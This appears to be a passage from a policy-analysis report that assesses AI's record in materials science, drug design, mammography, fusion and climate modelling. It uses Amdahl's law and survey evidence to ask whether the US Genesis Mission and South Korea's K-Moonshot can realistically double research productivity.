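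That is a rise from one successful sample to four, which could easily be luck. Fei and colleagues also set a low threshold, since the best solid electrolytes conduct at least 20 times better. The survey is more valuable than the success rate. It covered 72% of the possible pairs among 19 metals, and measurements of what does and doesn't conduct are the sort of data that scientific models need. But the agents choosing the experiments all ran on GPT-5, a general-purpose model, so a specialised model no longer makes the A-Lab's decisions. That makes the lab a weaker example for Belova and colleagues.

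*Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (Takahara, Nishio and colleagues, 2026) describes a Tokyo laboratory where AI agents grew thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a well-known battery material. In 18 experiments, the agents found that good crystals appear abruptly above a certain temperature and grow best between 650 and 690 °C. The agents didn't discover a new material, but their finding is specific enough for any other laboratory with the equipment to test.

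Predicting new compounds remains much harder. Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues tried to make 34 three-element compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so (*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, November 2026). They did not use GNoME's list, but the predictions rest on the same kind of calculation. The researchers melted the ingredients together with an electric arc, which is quick and cheap. Three of the 34 attempts produced new compounds with a predicted structure: GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si. A fourth produced a structure that nobody had reported, though not the predicted one. Ten of the failures came out disordered, and most of the others separated into a mixture of substances.

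Three in 34 is about 9%, though the true figure for these predictions could be higher because some of the failures might have formed by a slower method. Novelty is again a problem in other recent claims. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (2025) reports success with seven of 16 targets (44%), but Di Gianluca and colleagues note that six of the seven had been reported before. Microsoft's MatterGen, a model that generates crystal structures, proposed a tantalum-chromium oxide. A laboratory then made it in a disordered form, which chemists had already made in 1971. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, uses this case as an example of the difficulties these tools have with disorder.

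### An AI-designed drug

A new drug can be tested by whether patients improve, which is more direct evidence than an interpretation of an X-ray pattern. The drug that can most plausibly be credited to AI is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. One of Insilico's AI systems picked the protein to target, an enzyme called TNIK, and another designed the molecule. Insilico says it had a candidate ready for safety studies in only about 18 months.

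*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the mid-stage trial, which split 71 patients in China between a placebo and three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects were about as common on most of the schedules as on the placebo, although some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The trial also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a deep breath, which rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on the placebo.

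This is encouraging because the disease normally only gets worse. But the highest-dose group had 18 people and the placebo group 17, and the margins of error on the two averages overlap. Many drugs look good at this stage and fail in a larger trial.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further. Its developer, Takeda, reported in December 2025 that the pill had met its goals in two late-stage trials with about 1,800 patients in total. More than half of those who took it had at least a 90% improvement in their skin after 16 weeks. Whether it counts as AI-designed is debatable, because its inventors relied heavily on simulating the physics of how molecules bind and used machine learning to search faster. It is by far the most advanced AI-designed drug if it counts; otherwise the most advanced is probably rentosertib, for which the evidence comes from 71 patients.

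So far AI has mainly saved time before the trials begin. Neither case shows that it designs drugs better than the best chemists, who have taken many molecules just as far without it.

### Reading mammograms

The best medical evidence comes from breast cancer screening. Swedish researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by two radiologists, the usual practice in Europe, or by radiologists working with AI. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk scans, two read the high-risk ones, and the software marked suspicious areas for them.

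*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) found that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, against 73.8% for two radiologists without it. False alarms were no more common with AI. Interim results had already shown that it reduced radiologists' readings by 44%.

Some of the extra tumours might never have caused harm, so a better sign of benefit than the number detected is whether fewer women find a cancer between screenings. Those cancers were 12% less common with AI, at 1.55 per thousand women compared with 1.76, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data fit anything from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

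Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) found a similar result in Germany with a different company's software, in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Among about 460,000 women, radiologists who used AI found 17.6% more cancers. The radiologists chose when to use it, so this is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, but it came from ordinary clinics.

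The clearest recent case of a specialised system improving on expert practice comes from mammography, though the system still isn't superintelligence. A radiologist read every scan, so the trial tested radiologists working with the system, and it compared them with normal pairs of radiologists rather than the best in the world.

### Fusion and climate

In fusion, AI has done best at controlling existing machines. A tokamak holds hot plasma in a ring-shaped magnetic field, and the plasma's edge tends to release bursts of energy that could damage the walls of a power plant. Operators can prevent the bursts with extra magnetic fields, but these usually weaken the plasma. Finding the best fields with a conventional physics code takes tens of seconds, and by then the plasma has changed.

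Kim, Shousha and colleagues (2024), in *Highest fusion performance without harmful edge energy bursts in tokamak*, replaced that code with a neural network trained on its output. This cut the calculation to milliseconds, so the controller could adjust the fields while the plasma was running. The team, led from Princeton University and the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory, a national laboratory, suppressed the bursts on two tokamaks, DIII-D in San Diego and KSTAR in South Korea. The plasmas also performed better than earlier burst-free ones. Success on two machines is good evidence that the method doesn't depend on the quirks of one, although the same team produced both results.

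Specialised models have also made climate simulation faster. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit in Seattle, built an emulator called ACE that copies a conventional model of the global atmosphere. Watt-Meyer, Dresdner and colleagues (2023) report that ACE used about a hundredth of the original model's time and energy and stayed stable over a simulated century. A group that included scientists at Lawrence Livermore then trained ACE on the Energy Department's atmosphere model and got similarly small errors.

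A faster copy of a climate model lets scientists run far more simulations, which helps them study rare events. But it normally can't correct the original model's mistakes. The first version of ACE also learned from simulations that repeated the same sea temperatures every year, so scientists couldn't rely on it to predict how the climate would change as the world warmed.

Agents can also save time in running the original simulations. Argonne National Laboratory's *Scientists deploy AI agents to accelerate discovery of new materials* (2026) describes a set of agents that carry out complex materials simulations from start to finish, which normally takes specialist knowledge.

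### Better than experts, or only faster

| Case | Highest rung reached | Compared with experts |
|---|---|---|
| GNoME's stable crystals | Prediction, with 736 matched by other people's experiments | Far more predictions; usefulness unconfirmed |
| A-Lab, 2023 | Laboratory confirmation of syntheses, but of no agreed new compound | Saves time |
| A-Lab, lithium conductors | Laboratory confirmation | Saves time; improvement unconfirmed |
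| Lithium cobalt oxide films | Laboratory confirmation | No comparison |
| Rentosertib | Mid-stage trial, not replicated | Saves time; benefit unconfirmed |
| Mammography with AI | Use in clinics, with support from two countries | Better than two radiologists, as a team with people |
| Fusion edge control | Laboratory confirmation on two machines | Beyond any human operator |
| ACE climate emulator | Replication on a second model, in simulation | Saves time |

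Of these systems, only the fusion controller does something no person could. Its advantage is speed, as with a pocket calculator, but a fusion power plant would need that speed. None of the systems has produced an idea that the best people in its field couldn't have had.

### Cheap tests and the right test

The stronger results come from fields that already had good data and where each attempt can be tested quickly. Hospitals have archives of mammograms and records of which women later had cancer. A tokamak's instruments measure the plasma continuously, and a climate model can produce as much training data as the computing budget allows.

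GNoME also had plenty of data and a test that needed fairly little computing, and its problems show that these aren't enough. The network became very good at finding crystals that pass a DFT calculation. But the calculation didn't account for the mixing that happens in a hot furnace, so training didn't steer the network away from crystals that would mix.

One remedy is to screen compounds better before trying to make them. Di Gianluca and colleagues looked at a model that estimates, from a compound's formula alone, how likely its elements are to mix. It put the probability above 50% for nine of the ten compounds that came out disordered, and at 20% or less for the three new ones. Chemists could have used it to rule out those nine in advance. The model would have missed most of the compounds that separated into mixtures, so those would need another test.

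Another remedy is to choose a smaller field. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe an earlier project by Gautier and colleagues, who studied only one well-understood family of 483 possible compositions. They tried to make 16 of their predicted compounds, and 15 formed as predicted. This is the best success rate in the materials record and a good argument for specialising, though specifically for specialised knowledge, because the predictions came from conventional calculations and chemical analogy. Similar projects on less familiar compounds did badly, and in one of them all 15 candidates failed.

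The record is much harder to extend to fields where every test is slow. *Generative design of inorganic materials* (2026) identifies high temperatures and multi-step processing as the main obstacles to automating work on inorganic materials. In Berkeley's glovebox, the robots spend 76 minutes weighing, mixing and grinding each sample, and the furnace takes another 21 hours. Robots that worked instantly would shorten the time for a single sample by less than 6%.

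In such fields, AI has to help by choosing better experiments, so that people need to run fewer of them. This would matter most in drug development. About nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail, and the trials take far longer than the design work. If AI-designed drugs succeeded twice as often, that would be worth much more than finishing the design a year or two sooner. Rentosertib and zasocitinib alone can't show whether they do, because that would take dozens of completed trials.

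## Whether research productivity can double

The US government wants to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade, and South Korea wants to double its own by 2030. A few good discoveries don't show that research as a whole has become more productive. Research productivity is research output divided by research input, so whether either country succeeds will depend partly on what officials count.

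### What the governments would measure

The US government appears to have published neither a measure of research productivity nor a baseline. Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, promised in a letter to staff on launch day, published by the Department of Energy (2025), to double "the productivity and impact" of American science within a decade, and within five years at the national laboratories. He didn't explain how to measure productivity or impact. By June 2026 he was applying the goal to the country's "trillion dollar-a-year R&D engine", according to Nextgov's *Energy expects Genesis Mission will double R&D productivity in coming decade*, which calls the possible measures of progress "myriad".

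According to Gil's letter, the private sector accounts for two thirds of that trillion dollars, so the government doesn't control most of the research he wants to improve. Doubling the productivity of all that research would be equivalent to another trillion dollars of research a year, which is a lot to expect from a mission with $265 million in clearly new public money.

Whether the department reaches its target could depend on how it measures productivity. If it counted papers per scientist, it might reach the target early, because AI is good at writing papers. If it counted new medicines or working reactors per dollar, it would have to wait for trials and construction, and ten years might not be long enough to see any effect.

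The South Korean science ministry's draft K-Moonshot strategy of February 2026, *AI시대 과학기술 경쟁력 대도약을 위한 K-문샷 추진전략(안)*, defines doubling research productivity as doubling the country's share of the world's most-cited 1% of papers. That share was 4.1% in 2023, and the ministry wants it to reach 8.2% by 2030, which would put South Korea about fifth in the world. News reports of K-Moonshot's launch left out this measure.

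South Korea's 8.2% target for 2030 doesn't really measure productivity, because it leaves out the input. The country could reach it by hiring twice as many good scientists, with no change in what each one achieves. Because the target is a share, South Korea could also miss it even if its scientists made twice as many discoveries, if scientists elsewhere did the same. Papers also need time to collect citations, so the 2030 figure will probably depend on research already under way. It is still a better target than the American one, because anyone can look up the figure and check whether the ministry has met it.

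### How fast productivity would have to grow

To double in *n* years, a quantity has to grow by 2^(1/*n*) − 1 a year. Doubling in ten years requires growth of about 7.2% a year, in five years about 15%, and in four years about 19%. South Korea's baseline is from 2023, which nominally gives it seven years and a required rate of about 10%. If its share hadn't moved by the time K-Moonshot began in 2026, it would have four years left and need about 19%.

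Even 7.2% a year would be extraordinary if the best-known estimate of the current trend is right. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues found that American research productivity had fallen by about 5% a year on average since the 1930s. They define it through a simple equation:

economic growth from new ideas = research productivity × number of researchers

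The United States has employed a growing number of researchers, but economic growth has not sped up, so research productivity, measured as growth per researcher, must have fallen. The best example is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, but by the 2010s each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

Suppose the Energy Department adopted this measure. After ten years of 5% declines, productivity would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, of today's level. To double productivity instead, AI would have to make research 2 / 0.6, or about 3.3, times as productive as it would otherwise have been. That is a gain of 1.072 / 0.95 − 1, or about 13%, a year. The national laboratories, with only five years to double theirs, would need about 21% a year.

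The government could avoid this problem by defining the goal differently. Bloom and colleagues measure output as a percentage improvement, so a researcher who adds a million transistors to a chip counts as less productive if the chip already has a billion. Measured by transistors added per researcher, productivity in the same industry rose roughly a hundred-thousandfold. Both measures are valid. Percentages make sense for judging living standards, but a department that wanted to report success could choose a measure by which research productivity has been doubling for years.

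Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, seems to accept the gloomier view. In *Science: A New Golden Age*, he argues that scientific productivity has slowed and that drug approvals have stayed flat since the 1990s despite huge increases in biomedical funding. If he is right, Genesis has to reverse a decline in research productivity before it can double it.

### The bottleneck formula

A system that makes one part of research ten times faster doesn't make research ten times faster. Computer engineers have a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law, which *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) gives in this form:

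*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on work AI can accelerate, *s* is how many times faster that work becomes, and *S* is the speed-up of the whole project.

If AI can do 40 days of the work in a 100-day project ten times faster, those 40 days become 4. The other 60 are unchanged, so the project takes 64 days and is 100/64, or 1.56, times as fast. If AI can speed up 60 of the days by the same factor, the project takes 46 days and is 2.17 times as fast. The table shows how the overall speedup depends on the share of the work AI can accelerate and how much faster it does that work.

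| Share of work accelerated (*p*) | Twice as fast (*s* = 2) | Ten times as fast (*s* = 10) | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 60% | 1.43 | 2.17 | 2.50 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |
| 90% | 1.82 | 5.26 | 10.00 |

Doubling is impossible if *p* is below one half, however good the AI becomes. At exactly one half, doubling would require AI to do its part instantly.

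Some officials have promised far more than doubling. Gil said in February that research could one day go a hundred times faster, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). That would require AI to accelerate more than 99% of the work. One of K-Moonshot's missions is to make drug development at least ten times faster, which would require accelerating more than 90% of the work. Human trials alone take much more than a tenth of the time, so the mission will fail unless something shortens them.

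The formula also helps compare specialised and general systems. A specialised model usually speeds up a small share of the work (*p*) by a very large factor (*s*). If it makes 5% of a field's work a thousand times faster, the field speeds up by about 5%. A general assistant that makes half the work only 1.5 times faster speeds the field up by 20%. Fengli Xu of Tsinghua University describes a similar pattern in ScienceNews.dk's *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*. Few scientists at his lectures raise a hand when he asks whether AlphaFold would help their research, but 80 to 90% do when he offers them a junior PhD student instead. A specialised model is worth more if the rest of the work has to wait for the 5% it speeds up.

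### Experiments, trials, construction and approval

AI already does some parts of research very quickly. In an early demonstration, a team at Google DeepMind (2024) used Gemini to extract specific data from the relevant parts of a collection of 200,000 papers within a day. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* describes two systems, Google's Co-Scientist and FutureHouse's Robin, that did weeks or months of reading, forming hypotheses and interpreting data in hours. But if that work takes three months of a ten-year drug project, eliminating it shortens the project by only 2.5%.

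The slow steps are mostly physical or legal. Cells take days to grow, and the lithium samples in Berkeley's glovebox spend 21 hours in the furnace. A trial has to last long enough for patients to get better or worse. Builders need years to finish a fusion plant, and regulators need time to decide whether a reactor is safe. A good idea then has to reach the market, and new companies can run out of money before they have a product to sell, a stage IFP calls the "valley of death".

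Human decisions can also limit the pace of research. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies Amdahl's law to AI-assisted work. It assumes that the novel part of a task needs human judgement, so AI agents can't speed it up, however many are added. This implies that AI will help least with the most original research, though the result comes from a model and simulations, not from measurements of real scientists.

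One weakness of the simple formula is that it divides work into parts that AI accelerates and parts that it leaves alone. *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* also gives a general version, in which each step has its own share of the time, *w*, and its own speed-up:

*S* = 1 / (*w*₁/*s*₁ + *w*₂/*s*₂ + …)

A hypothetical project spends 50% of its time on reading, planning and analysis, 40% on experiments and 10% waiting for approval. If AI makes the first part ten times faster and changes nothing else, the project goes 1.82 times as fast. If AI also picks better experiments, so that the team needs a third fewer of them, the project goes 2.4 times as fast. Making reading, planning and analysis instantaneous, with no change to the experiments, would only double the project's speed. Modest help with experiments would therefore do more to double research productivity than further speeding up reading,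 planning and analysis.

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) bases an economic model on similar quantities: the share of research tasks AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. The strength of the bottlenecks varies a lot between fields. Chemists can sometimes replace an experiment with more calculation, but a cancer drug still has to go through its final trial.

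Governments could speed up some slow steps without any AI. Kratsios reports that American researchers often spend half their time on paperwork and administration, and that some grants take nearly two years from application to award. Halving that paperwork would give these researchers 50% more time for research, and abolishing it would double their research time. Agencies can't abolish all of it, since someone has to check how the money was spent, but Kratsios is right that research using even excellent AI will face the same administrative delays as other research.

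### What scientists report

Scientists report that AI saves them time, but far too little to double their output. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain and found an average saving of nearly seven hours a week. According to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026), this average covers only those who reported a net saving, so the figure for all scientists is lower.

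Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week means doing the same work in 33 hours, a productivity gain of about 21%. In a 50-hour week, which is probably closer to what scientists work, the gain is about 16%. To double their output this way, scientists would have to save half their working time. The Korean strategy document cites a similar figure from the consultancy McKinsey, which expects AI to make research and development at least 1.2 times as fast in several industries.

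Some of the saved time goes on checking the AI's work. According to Codreanu, 89% of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter (Hall, 2026, *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*). If the seven hours saved don't already account for checking, many scientists keep only about five.

The answers also show bottlenecks forming where the formula predicts. About 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved over the previous two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for about 41% and shrunk for about 25%. A longer list of hypotheses could be useful if it lets scientists test only the best ones, but the extra ideas add nothing to output if scientists test as many as before and choose them no better.

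Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI, and many of the team work for Google, which sells AI. People are also poor judges of how much time a tool saves them. These problems would mostly exaggerate the benefits, so the survey is decent evidence that the gain so far is well short of doubling, though it is weaker evidence about the models of 2030.

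Besides the survey, the team analysed 15 million conversations with Gemini and an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised models. They found little overlap in how scientists use the two kinds of model. General models are used mainly for analysis, coding and writing, and specialised ones for predictions and generating data. The two therefore speed up different parts of the work, so a country that wants a high *p* will need both.

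OpenAI's figures are similar. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists using ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages, so scientists used ChatGPT most in the stages that were already the fastest. About 98% of the 250 people surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. But EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the question concerned an imaginary discovery ten years away, and that the answers measure expectations rather than results.

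### The study MIT disavowed

For about six months, economists seemed to have much better evidence, from a study that appeared to measure results in a real laboratory with a proper comparison group. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted a paper about a large company that had supposedly introduced an AI tool to its materials scientists in random order. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents.

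In May 2025, after an internal review, MIT said it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and that the research should be withdrawn. Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), which had mentioned the paper, now carries an editor's note with MIT's statement.

The paper's numbers are not reliable evidence for or against a large effect. Now that it has been discredited, the best apparent evidence of such an effect is gone, but that doesn't show that AI is useless to materials scientists. Even if the 44% gain had been real, it would have been less than half of what the two governments promise.

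### More papers, fewer topics

Scientists who use AI seem to do well by the usual measures. The Korean strategy cites research in which they publish 3.02 times as many papers and receive 4.84 times as many citations as other scientists. These figures match those in the later version of a study by Hao, Xu and colleagues (2024), *AI Expands Scientists' Impact but Contracts Science's Focus*, which analysed millions of papers and eventually appeared in *Nature*.

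Comparing scientists who use AI with those who don't can't fully separate the effect of the tool from other differences between the two groups, so it doesn't show that AI triples a scientist's output. Ambitious scientists in well-funded laboratories are more likely to adopt new tools, and many of them would have published more anyway.

Hao and colleagues also found that AI-assisted research covers a narrower range of topics, by nearly 5% according to the American radio station WKMS (2026). James Evans, one of the researchers, said on air that more papers and citations help individual scientists survive, but that science has "a public goods problem" if they all let AI steer them towards subjects with plenty of data. The scientists in Codreanu's survey reported a similar shift towards safer questions.

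A 5% reduction is small, and some narrowing may be harmless, since some topics are unexplored for good reason. But South Korea's target counts citations, so if AI draws scientists into crowded fields where many others will cite them, the country could reach 8.2% while learning less about new topics. Evans told ScienceNews.dk that AI currently completes work in existing fields faster than it opens up new questions, though he thinks this may change.

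### Tacit knowledge and good questions

Philosophers have a more basic objection: scientists know things they can't write down. Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher, called this tacit knowledge. His usual example was that nearly everyone can recognise a face without being able to explain how. In the 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new kind of laser, and found that none had succeeded from written instructions alone. They needed contact with someone who had already built one. An AI trained on the scientific literature likewise has only what was written down.

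Judgement about which questions matter may also be tacit. Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French research institute Inria, argues in *AI-Driven Science and the Genesis Mission* (2026) that students pick it up from mentors over many years. He worries that universities will train fewer scientists once AI does the routine work, and that eventually nobody will be able to tell when the AI is wrong. He also points out that penicillin and the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang were not discovered by following a roadmap.

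Jeannot proposes testing whether an AI given everything physicists knew in 1905 would discover special relativity. He doubts that it would, because language models recombine what they have learned, while Einstein had to abandon part of what he had learned.

The test is too hard to show much, since almost every physicist alive in 1905 failed it. Jeannot's own examples also count against his description of language models. He mentions an OpenAI model that disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and another that solved a different Erdős problem with a 90-year-old technique nobody had thought to apply. The second result was a discovery even though it recombined existing ideas. Claude's part in the computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 is stronger evidence, though Jeannot doesn't cite it. Mathematicians had, however, chosen all three problems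 long before.

Machines can acquire some tacit knowledge. Nobody could write down rules for recognising faces, but neural networks learned to do it from examples. A laboratory that records every movement, failure and sensor reading would capture much that never gets into a paper. Experts can also write down more than they usually do, as Anthropic's protein designers did in their 30,000-token prompt for Claude.

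Choosing questions is harder to learn from examples, because the results of a good choice may take decades to appear. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) argues that once reasoning is plentiful, the scarce step is deciding which simulation or experiment to run next. It proposes choosing by plausibility, cost and how much the result would reduce uncertainty. That is a good rule for picking the next experiment within a project, but it doesn't help in picking the project, because an experiment can remove a lot of uncertainty about something nobody needs to know. The AI research agents that gave up their most ambitious aims within a day are a reason to keep people in charge of choosing projects for now.

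Liao and colleagues found that scientists often ask ChatGPT to suggest broad directions, but usually bring their own idea when they are working out a specific question. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) treats deciding what to work on as one of the "weak links" that hold back growth. A computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

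None of this makes doubling impossible. Choosing a question takes little of a scientist's time, so leaving it to people barely lowers *p*. The danger is that AI could lead scientists to less valuable questions. If it made a group 2.17 times as fast but the questions were worth 10% less on average, the real gain would be a factor of 1.95. Jeannot's worry about training is more serious in the long run, but the harm wouldn't show up in a ten-year target, because a country can cut its student numbers for a decade before it runs out of experienced scientists.

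### The optimists' case

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that AI could do much more than double research productivity. Human research effort, it estimates, grows by less than 5% a year, while the research effort AI could supply is growing about 25-fold a year. Once AI supplies as much as people do, total effort should grow far faster than it ever has, and a century of technological progress might happen in a decade.

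This is compatible with Bloom and colleagues' findings. If ideas keep getting harder to find, the obvious response is to put more effort into finding them, and AI could supply more of that effort than any university could by training researchers. But *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the American policy group EIG, notes that the world has already added a great many researchers, and predicts that people will keep running into barriers when they try to use new ideas.

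Whether productivity rises in the optimists' scenario also depends on whether AI agents count as researchers. If agents increase the number of researchers a thousandfold and discoveries tenfold, productivity falls by 99% when the agents are counted and rises tenfold when only people are. Output per dollar is the most useful measure here because it includes what governments and companies pay to run the agents.

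*AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) is optimistic about AI research, though it accepts that experiments may remain the slowest step. It argues that AI can compare past results with competing hypotheses on a scale no person could, and so design a better next experiment. It also expects AI to search sets of possible theories too large for people to work through, such as models of gravity or combinations of genes. The formula can't represent discoveries that people would never have made, whatever the value of *s*, because it assumes that AI does the same research faster.

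They also argue from averages. The slowest step of a project limits the whole project, but separate fields don't limit each other, so their outputs can be added up. Suppose a fifth of a country's research is in fields such as software and mathematics, where a computer can check most of the work. If those fields became six times as productive, the country's research productivity would double (0.2 × 6 + 0.8 = 2), even if fields such as fusion, drugs and materials became no more productive.

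That may be the most likely way for the United States to meet its target. It would be an odd way for Genesis to succeed, because its challenges are mostly in the other four fifths, and it depends on counting the sixth software result as worth as much as the first. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the wider disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. AI companies expect large effects on growth within years, while the economists he discusses have a model in which output is only 4% higher by 2040.

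### Raising the share with autonomous laboratories

The most direct way to raise *p* is to include experiments in it. South Korea's strategy calls for autonomous laboratories that run 24 hours a day, starting with biology and materials, and send their data automatically to a national platform. The ministry wants AI to form hypotheses and carry out experiments alongside researchers by 2030, and to make discoveries fully autonomously by 2035.

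Robots that work around the clock speed up research wherever a sample would otherwise sit until a person could attend to it. A week has 168 hours, so a robot can attend to an experiment for about four times as long as someone who works 40. It can't make cells grow or furnaces heat any faster. A laboratory can compensate by running many samples at once, but ten furnaces cost about ten times as much as one. Output per dollar rises only if the robots are cheaper than the people they replace, or choose samples better than those people do.

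James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that today's automated laboratories can be prohibitively expensive and can handle only a limited range of experiments, "mostly some chemistry". Experiments on animals are much harder to automate. The technology is therefore likely to raise *p* first in chemistry and materials and last in medicine, where slow steps hold research back most.

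Costs may fall as more companies build automated laboratories. IFP lists Lila Sciences, Periodic Labs and Radical AI as start-ups that have raised significant capital to do so. It advises the Energy Department to take on work that companies won't, and gives the example of a national laboratory's partnership with Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, to automate experiments on microbes that live without oxygen.

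Faster laboratories will also need faster checking. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders, and calls for new ways to sustain peer review. If a scientist needs an afternoon to verify each robot's result, verification will become the next bottleneck.

The United States could run its own experiment to find out how much of this works. Kratsios wants science agencies to set up units with the authority to run controlled experiments on how they award money. One of these units could take all the good proposals that ask for time on the Genesis platform, award the time by lottery if there isn't enough for everyone, and after five years compare the projects that got time with those that didn't. The department would have to decide beforehand what counts as output, which it has so far avoided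 doing for the mission as a whole.
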